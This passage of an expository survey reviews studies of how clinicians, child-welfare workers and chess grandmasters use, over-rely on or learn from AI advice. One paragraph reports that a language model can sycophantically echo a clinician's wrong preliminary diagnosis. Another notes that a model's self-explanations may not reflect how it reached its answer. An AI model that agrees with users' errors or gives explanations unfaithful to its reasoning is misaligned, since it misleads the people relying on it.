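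Even these rates can exaggerate the model's influence, because Doctor A might have made 10 of the 16 mistakes without any advice. To find out what she would have decided alone, researchers can ask for her answer before showing her the model's, or give her some comparable patients without advice. The first method reveals every change of mind, but a doctor who has already committed to an answer may react differently to advice.

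### Whether expertise changes trust

Experts should be better than novices at adjusting their trust, since they can recognize a wrong answer. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared the two groups using photographs of insects, spiders and related animals. About half of the 111 people in the analysis were university students who knew little about the subject. The others were students and practitioners with at least a year of university courses in entomology or a related field.

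All participants reviewed the same 40 photographs, each with a species name and a highlighted region that supposedly explained the identification. The classifier was fake, and only 19 of its 40 answers were right. Some participants saw all the right answers first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.

The order strongly affected the experienced group's trust but had no detectable effect on the novices'. Experienced people who saw the right answers first began with high trust and lowered it once the errors started. Those who saw the 21 errors first began with little trust, which rose only slightly during the 19 right answers that followed. Only 8 of these 27 people reported any increase. One had noticed that the classifier was improving but wrote that its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous." The novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy in either order.

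Expertise therefore made people's trust respond to evidence, but more readily to evidence against the classifier than to evidence for it. This could be a problem for a hospital that installs a poor early version of a model and later fixes it. Still, distrust is reasonable when a classifier is wrong more than half the time. The participants only gave ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the distrustful experts would have rejected the last 19 answers if they had needed to make a decision.

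Developers who want domain experts to trust a model have to guess what information will persuade them. *What is Interpretable?* (Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar, 2018) tested such guesses with a neural network that predicted whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. Fourteen doctors saw different sequences of information about the network and rated their confidence in it. Thirty machine-learning experts saw the same material and estimated how confident an average doctor would be.

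Four sequences gave doctors more confidence than the one the machine-learning experts had expected to work best. Doctors also gave higher ratings to being able to change a patient's details and see how the predicted risk changed than to learning whether each patient had survived, the opposite of what the experts had expected. The longest sequence in the first part of the test produced less confidence than some shorter ones. These differences were not yet statistically significant, so Lahav and colleagues planned to recruit more people.

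The system in this experiment used the doctors' ratings to find the sequence that produced the most confidence. It did not check whether that confidence was warranted, so it could equally have increased their confidence in a bad model. Changing a patient's details, which shows how the model behaves, affected the doctors' confidence more than seeing patients' outcomes did, although only the outcomes show whether the model is right.

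Experts with similar knowledge can also disagree. Ooge and Verbert (2021), in *Trust in Prediction Models*, showed forecasts of food prices to four professionals in agriculture and food, all experienced in predictive modeling. Two trusted the forecasts and two didn't. One trusted a rising forecast because prices usually rise, while another distrusted it because he had expected a gentler slope. Judging a forecast by one's expectations can expose a faulty model, but it also leads people to reject a good model when it captures something they didn't know.

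The pilot had only four participants, so it can't show how common such differences are. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect them. It divides expertise into formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge of how to apply it, and personal knowledge from experience. A person can have each kind about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the setting where people use the model. A cardiologist might know the theory of heart failure but not that the local clinic records one symptom unreliably. A nurse there might know about the records but not the theory, so which of them notices a model's error depends on what caused it.

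### Wrong advice about X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, measured reliance as well as opinions. They gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and diagnostic advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

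The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but it affected their diagnoses no less. A survey of their opinions would therefore have been misleading about what they did. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong.

| Diagnoses in the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| One right | 44.2% | 40.9% |
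| Both right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Gaube and colleagues call the people in the first row "susceptible," but two cases are too few to identify a lasting trait. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each of these cases right, 25% would get both wrong and 25% both right, which is close to the actual figures. Every X-ray in the experiment also came with advice, so the physicians might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

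A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI system were correct, to establish its credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

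| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with only good advice would not have shown the value of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them less careful. Starting with correct suggestions could also make the result more realistic, since a hospital is unlikely to keep a system that fails in its first week.

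### Choosing antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose an antidepressant for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw eight cases with a good recommendation, four with a poor one and, for comparison, five without advice. The recommendations supposedly came from machine-learning models. A panel of five specialists had rated every drug for every patient, and a choice scored 1 if the panel considered it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor.

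Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Good recommendations raised the average to 0.384, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Poor recommendations lowered it significantly, to 0.299. Over all 12 cases with advice, the clinicians averaged 0.356, so the gains and losses canceled out. Their confidence in their choices hardly changed.

Ignoring good recommendations lowered the clinicians' scores more than poor recommendations did, although the harm from poor ones received most of the attention. Accepting all eight good recommendations would have scored 1.0 on those cases, and accepting all 12, including the poor ones, would have scored 0.667 overall. But the clinicians had no record of good performance to justify accepting every recommendation, because Jacobs and colleagues labeled each one as coming from a different model. The low scores also depend on the panel's strict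 standard, since several drugs can be reasonable for the same patient.

Here too, what clinicians said about the advice didn't reliably show whether they used it. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning found the recommendations more useful than others did, but chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

The experiment also compared several kinds of explanation. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. One real explanation listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. The other gave rules of thumb for prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

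| Explanation | Score with good recommendations | Score with poor recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when they saw a poor recommendation explained by patient features than when they had no advice. Most of the fall, from 0.357 to 0.298, also occurred when the poor recommendation had no explanation. The further fall to 0.262 with an explanation could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that explanations did not protect clinicians from poor advice, but it does not show that they made the advice more harmful.

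### Explanations of biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize a systematic fault in a model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They saw two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations in the form of heat maps for the chest X-rays.

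| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, but this was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have slightly increased the loss or recovered more than half of it, but not all of it.

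These figures also give a rough idea of how many biased predictions would cancel the benefit of good ones. If a share e of the predictions are biased, clinicians without heat maps break even when

(1 − e) × 2.9 = e × 11.3

This gives e = 2.9/14.2, or about 20%. Above that share, the clinicians would be more accurate without the model. The calculation assumes that they react to each prediction in the same way however common the faults are, but they might check less carefully if they rarely found an error.

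One biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. To discover the fault, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realize that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. That takes more steps than noticing the snow in the husky experiment, and the clinicians' task was to diagnose patients, not to evaluate the model.

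### Persuasion, or the wrong kind of explanation

These results may mean that explanations mainly persuade people. A reason would make any recommendation look more credible, so people would follow both good and bad advice more often without getting better at telling them apart. This would explain why the law students approved a biased bail model after reading a misleading explanation.

The experiments with clinicians support the persuasion account less well. If heat maps were merely persuasive, clinicians who saw them should have followed the biased model more and become less accurate. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the maps, though the difference may be due to chance. In the antidepressant experiment, the scores for explanations based on patient features fit the persuasion account, but the differences are too small to support it with any confidence.

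The other interpretation is that the explanations did not give professionals anything they could check. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model detected there, which was also the problem with the two species of fox. A list of patient features can show that heart disease influenced a recommendation, but not whether the drug is safe for someone with heart disease. A psychiatrist can compare a rule about prescribing with what they already know, and clinicians who saw such rules had the highest score of any group given a poor recommendation. That difference wasn't significant either, so it is a reason for further tests, not evidence that rules work.

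*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, gives some support to this second view, reporting that people defer to a program more when its output is harder to verify. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* explores the same idea by comparing formats of written explanation in radiology.

To choose between the two interpretations, researchers must show participants both good and bad advice, each with and without explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but every recommendation in the study was correct, so people who believed whatever they read would have produced the same result. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* has the same limit, because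 the benefit it reports is for correct advice.

Explanations may also add little when the predictions are good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Predictions alone raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps as explanations raised it to 88.5%.

### Doctors and language models

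Recent trials have tested what doctors do with large language models, which can give a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

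Doctors with access to the model did hardly better than those without it, which looks like under-reliance. They may have rejected good advice, but they may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did, or not asked at all. The trial compared overall scores, so it can't separate these causes.

Trials with planted errors measure the opposite problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

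Graders scored the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). These scores include the three cases that were the same for both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points.

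The physicians had learned to question the output and didn't have to consult it, but these two common safeguards were not enough. The trial can't show whether the safeguards helped, because every physician had both. It also had no group without recommendations, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse for the physicians than no advice.

The researchers chose the number of errors, so the result shows how doctors react to mistakes, not how often a language model makes them. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to notice. Most of the randomized trials have also used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, whereas in a clinic a doctor could ask the patient another question or order a test.

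### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tried to show doctors when to be careful with a language model's advice. The study gave six cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians who had training in AI. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

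The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that changing how a system presents its advice can reduce the harm from wrong recommendations. The interval is wide, so the benefit could be small.

It is also unclear why the warnings worked. The physicians may have examined the doubtful cases more closely, as Qazi and colleagues intended, or they may have transferred their reliance from one language model to three others. These would lead to different results if all the models made the same mistake. A planted error exists only in the altered recommendation, so other models have a good chance of catching it. Real errors may come from gaps in the medical literature that all the models learned from. In that case the light would be green despite the error, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it might check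 even less.

Another proposal is to have doctors record their own answers before they see the model's, which should make the advice less likely to determine what they look for. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague for an opinion after they have looked at a case, whereas an automatic system may give its answer first. They suggest that showing advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. However, the physicians in the 2025 trial could choose whether to consult the recommendations and were still misled.

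The neurosurgeons' results show that people can benefit from seeing a prediction after reading scans without one. But nobody in that study saw the prediction first, so the results don't show whether the order helped.

A clinician who uses a language model also needs to keep their first answer from the model. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's wrong preliminary diagnosis can lead a model to give the same wrong answer, which the clinician may then take as confirmation. The article suggests that clinician and model record independent judgments before either sees a proposed diagnosis, but presents this as a hypothesis for future research. Even if this did not improve decisions, a hospital could use the records to count how often advice changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it changed a wrong answer to a right one.

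### Language models in real consultations

Doctors may behave differently when they treat real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with medical consultations. To check whether doctors had copied PreA's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received its help from the notes of those who hadn't. The classifier did little better than guessing. The two sets of notes also didn't differ significantly in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

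The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is evidence against widespread copying, but the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly suggested what they would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show how doctors would have reacted to a serious error by the chatbot.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

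A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test of that question in another profession. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that summarizes hundreds of facts from public records as a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the estimate for removal is 18 or higher, a worker who decides not to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

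The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some inputs wrongly. For example, some database queries had returned zero when they should have found a record. Most scores were still correct or close, but some were wrong enough to change whether the approval rule applied. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

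The workers' decisions changed noticeably after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These were real decisions about children, and the scoring errors were not introduced for the study.

The workers could do this partly because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarizes the research, emphasizes that workers had access to the correct history and enough autonomy to act on it. By contrast, a radiologist who gets a wrong suggestion about a mammogram has only the image to check it against.

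The workers may not have realized that a score was faulty. If a worker considers the call and the records as well as the score, and the score is much too low, the other information still points to an investigation and makes the worker more likely to order one. This protects children just as well, without requiring the worker to detect the error. The study also compared the displayed score with what the tool should have shown, not with what was happening in the family. It therefore shows that workers could compensate for faulty inputs, but not that they could recognize when a correctly calculated score was wrong about a child.

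De-Arteaga and colleagues also explain why, in this job, whether workers follow a score is a poor measure of whether they trust it. Besides the risk to the child, workers must consider what the caller said, whether someone has recently investigated the family, and how many investigators are available, so they can believe a high score and still have a good reason not to send anyone.

### A field trial in child protection

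*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured what happened to children in a randomized trial with a sample of 4,681. The trial took place in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to discuss new reports. For a random set of families, the team could consult a tool that scored the risk of a child entering foster care within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. The score used past child-welfare records that the workers could already see. Consulting the tool was voluntary, and teams did so in at least 73% of decisions.

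Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, which Grimon and Mills built from hospital records, also improved slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, not by investigating more families.

The workers also did not investigate more children with high scores. By a simple measure of reliance, the tool would seem to have had little effect. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers considered how much an investigation would help a child, which can differ from the child's risk. A family may have a high score because of an old problem that other services are already handling. A new partner in the home or another recent change may matter more, and the score doesn't include everything the caller reports.

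The teams' written notes support this account. When workers had the tool, they appear to have discussed more of the information it lacked, such as family structure and how the current situation differed from the past. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the team some effort searching through a family's history and left more time for the current report. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately.

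Workers in the county had investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, after accounting for risk. With the tool, they investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm. Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, so this finding is less certain than the overall one. Differences in harm by ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by about half, but the changes weren't statistically significant by the usual standard.

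The trial is stronger evidence about professional work than the experiments with written cases, because it randomized access to the tool and measured outcomes outside the agency's control. It did not compare explanations, and the teams may have benefited from discussing each family as a group. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the tool's developers, helps lead the wider research program that includes the study.

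Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting an algorithm decide which families to investigate was neither legal nor practical, so their estimate relies on assumptions about what would have happened to children in cases where the workers and the tool would have decided differently.

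## Exchanging estimates, reasons and new concepts in conversation

The child-protection teams in that trial could combine a score based on past records with what a caller had just told them. To see how much two such sources can add to each other, suppose 10% of patients with a certain complaint have a particular illness. A model uses a laboratory result that multiplies the odds of the illness by 6. The doctor hasn't seen the result but has heard the patient's history, which multiplies the odds by 3.

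| Evidence used | Odds of the illness | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| History only (the doctor) | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Laboratory result only (the model) | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Both | 18 to 9 | 67% |

Averaging the two estimates gives 32.5%, less than half the correct figure. Changing the weights doesn't help, since no average of 25% and 40% can exceed 40%. The estimates come from different evidence that points the same way, but averaging treats them as rival guesses from the same evidence. If treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good, the threshold for treatment is 50%, and only the correct figure exceeds it.

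Multiplying by both factors is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the patient has the illness. Among patients with the illness, those with the history must be as likely as the rest to have the abnormal result, and the same must hold among patients without the illness. If everyone with the abnormal result also had the history, the history would add no information once the result was known, and the right answer would be 40%.

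The doctor can combine the model's evidence with their own without seeing the laboratory result. Because the doctor knows that the starting figure was 10%, they can work out from the model's 40% that its evidence multiplied the odds by 6, then multiply their own odds by 6. But the doctor has to know that the model hasn't already used the history, or they risk counting it twice.

### Testing whether experts know something the model doesn't

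A doctor may know something important that a model doesn't, but use it poorly and so be less accurate overall. Comparing their accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the doctor has information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a direct test for such information. The test needs only the model's inputs, the expert's decision and the outcome for each of a set of past cases.

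1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's actual decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, then count the errors again. Repeat this many times, for instance 1,000.
4. If the actual decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, conclude that the expert was using something the inputs don't contain.

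The hypothesis under test is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that once we know the inputs X, the expert's decision Ŷ tells us nothing more about the outcome Y. If that is true, the two patients in a pair are interchangeable as far as the expert can tell, and swapping the decisions should raise the number of errors about as often as it lowers it.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with stomach or intestinal bleeding. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome: urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

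| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by the physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone who scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone who scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The test showed that the physicians could distinguish between patients with the same score, although on accuracy alone the hospitals could have let the score decide. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. In 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. The physicians had admitted the right patient, the one with the bad outcome, in 42 of the 44. If they had been guessing, the chance of doing at least that well would have been about 1 in 18 billion.

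In the other 956 pairs, a swap wouldn't have changed the number of errors, so they provide no evidence either way. The test therefore shows convincingly that the physicians had extra information, but not that it would often change a decision. The physicians' own decisions may also explain some of the result. A patient who has gone home can't receive urgent hospital treatment, so admission could make a "bad outcome" more likely and make the physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting readmissions, and they point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on urgent treatment. They still list the effect of decisions on outcomes as an important limitation of the method.

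The extra information might be simple. For example, a physician can ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score. If that explained the result, the hospital could add a question about medication to the score. Other information, such as how a patient reacts to touch, is harder to turn into an input.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes using an expert's judgment to separate cases that an algorithm can't distinguish. Suppose 100 patients have identical inputs and 40 of them are ill, so the model gives each a risk of 40%. A doctor is worried about 50 of them, and 30 of those are ill, compared with 10 of the other 50. The model can then predict 60% for the patients who worry the doctor and 20% for the rest. The doctor doesn't have to estimate a probability or explain the worry. The paper proves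 that this method improves on any feasible algorithm's predictions, and finds that human judgment can improve predictions for specific cases even where the algorithm is better than humans on average.

### Exchanging estimates until they agree

With that method, information passes only from the doctor to the model. In an agreement protocol, the two respond to each other's estimates. The idea goes back to a theorem the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two perfectly rational people start with the same beliefs and then receive different information. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal.

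Doctors aren't perfectly rational and don't share a model's prior beliefs, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) makes weaker assumptions. For each patient, the model first gives a probability. The doctor replies with their own, which may take the model's into account. The model then revises its estimate, and they take turns until two successive estimates differ by no more than a small amount ε. Both then learn the outcome before the next patient arrives. With the patient above, the model would give 40%, the doctor would answer 67%, and the model could revise its estimate to 67% in the third round.

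The main assumption is *conversation calibration*. Among all the patients for whom the doctor answers 70% after the model has given 40%, about 70% must have the illness. The same must hold for every other combination of a reply and the estimate before it, whether the doctor or the model is replying.

This condition is enough to make disagreement shrink. Let h be the doctor's estimate, m the model's reply, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. If the model's replies are calibrated in this way, then on average over many patients

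(h − y)² = (h − m)² + (m − y)²

The left side is the squared error of the doctor's estimate, and the last term is the squared error of the model's reply. The reply is therefore more accurate, and the improvement equals the squared disagreement. If the two still differ by more than ε for a share δ of the patients, the next reply lowers the average error by at least δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so they can disagree this much at most 1/(δε²) times.

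With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. The actual number may be far smaller, as it was in the example, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a conversation short enough for a clinic. Collina and colleagues also give a version in which the doctor and the model exchange proposed actions, such as ordering a scan or starting treatment. The conversation ends when, by each one's own estimates, the other's proposal is nearly as good as theirs. The limit is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values, where ε is now the difference in how good the actions are. Doctors would probably find this version easier, since they choose actions every day but seldom state probabilities.

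Collina and colleagues show how to convert any existing model into one whose replies are approximately calibrated, whoever it is talking to, but a doctor can't be converted this way. The clinicians whose accuracy fell when they saw a biased model's predictions were probably not calibrated in this sense, because they gave the predictions too much weight. The guarantee also requires a long series of patients whose outcomes become known, and an emergency physician may never learn what happened to a patient who went home.

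Even when all the assumptions hold, the final estimate may not use all the evidence. The theorem guarantees only that it will be more accurate than the doctor's and the model's initial estimates. For example, an illness might occur when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, each present in half of the population independently of the other. The model has the patient's result for one variant, and the doctor has the result for the other. Each gives a probability of 50%, so they agree immediately and the protocol stops. Both estimates are perfectly calibrated, but sharing either result would have established for certain whether the patient had the illness.

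Exchanging estimates worked in the earlier example because each estimate revealed the full weight of the evidence behind it. In the gene example, neither fact changes the probability by itself, so the estimates reveal nothing. A doctor and a model can't discover that they are in this situation by exchanging only estimates. They would have to share the facts themselves.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

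Sometimes what a model has learned is a way of seeing a problem that its users lack, rather than a fact like a laboratory result. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach experts this kind of knowledge from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Been Kim, one of the researchers, had earlier worked on letting people correct a model through examples, and this study also used examples to teach the experts.

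The researchers defined a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, the numbers its neural network computes for a chess position. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a vector v that solved this problem:

minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

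zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t steps of AlphaZero's preferred continuation and of the worse one. The condition requires the concept to be more strongly present in the preferred continuation. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero, much as Lasso does when LIME selects words. An all-zero vector would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the preferred continuation presumably has to score higher by some margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

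This produces many vectors, most of them useless for teaching. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help another program. They chose as the student an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A student trained on positions illustrating a concept improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

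To filter out ideas that people already had, the researchers kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the first stage, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors remained. Passing this check shows that a concept is unusual in human play as AlphaZero's network represents that play, so a grandmaster may still know the idea but rarely use it.

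Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each worked on a different set of three or four. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

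| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

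All four players improved, but Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters who solved the second set of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions, or after studying random positions from its games. They acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted players to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to this. The tests with the student program give better evidence that individual concepts can be taught, because they compared training on a concept with training on random positions.

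The statistics are also weaker than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Since the total gain was 11 puzzles, those results imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, and it isn't clear how they got 0.12. At 0.3, the gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but much less certain. Schut and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

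The method would be harder to apply in medicine than in chess, where players can judge an unfamiliar idea by whether it wins games. The pneumonia model's asthma pattern also surprised doctors, and another program could easily have learned it from examples, so it would have passed filters for novelty and teachability. Doctors who learned it would then have sent home asthma patients who needed hospital care.

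Such concepts may also be hard to describe in words. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the center, inside another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strong play. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or they may just store familiar ideas in a form that the researchers' method couldn't read.

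### A model that explains itself in conversation

The grandmasters had to learn from finished solutions. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might understand AlphaZero's plans better if they could try their own moves against it and see how it responded. With a large language model, an expert can also ask questions in ordinary words. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose making use of this.

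Their proposal requires the model to take the initiative, for example by clarifying something the person hasn't asked about. The explanation must also develop over several turns, and the model must keep track of what the person knows and misunderstands, so that the person can understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model without its help. One such method, LIME, gives a cardiologist and a nurse the same list of weights.

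One of the paper's examples is a language model that has AlphaZero's knowledge of chess. If a player understood sacrifices but had trouble with slow maneuvering, the model could choose puzzles just beyond the player's ability. It could also introduce a new word for an idea that has no human name, and the player could then ask about that idea. All the paper's examples are hypothetical, and it argues for a direction of research rather than testing a system.

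In the 1970s, TEIRESIAS could already explain MYCIN's conclusions in conversation by showing the rules MYCIN had applied. A language model, by contrast, generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

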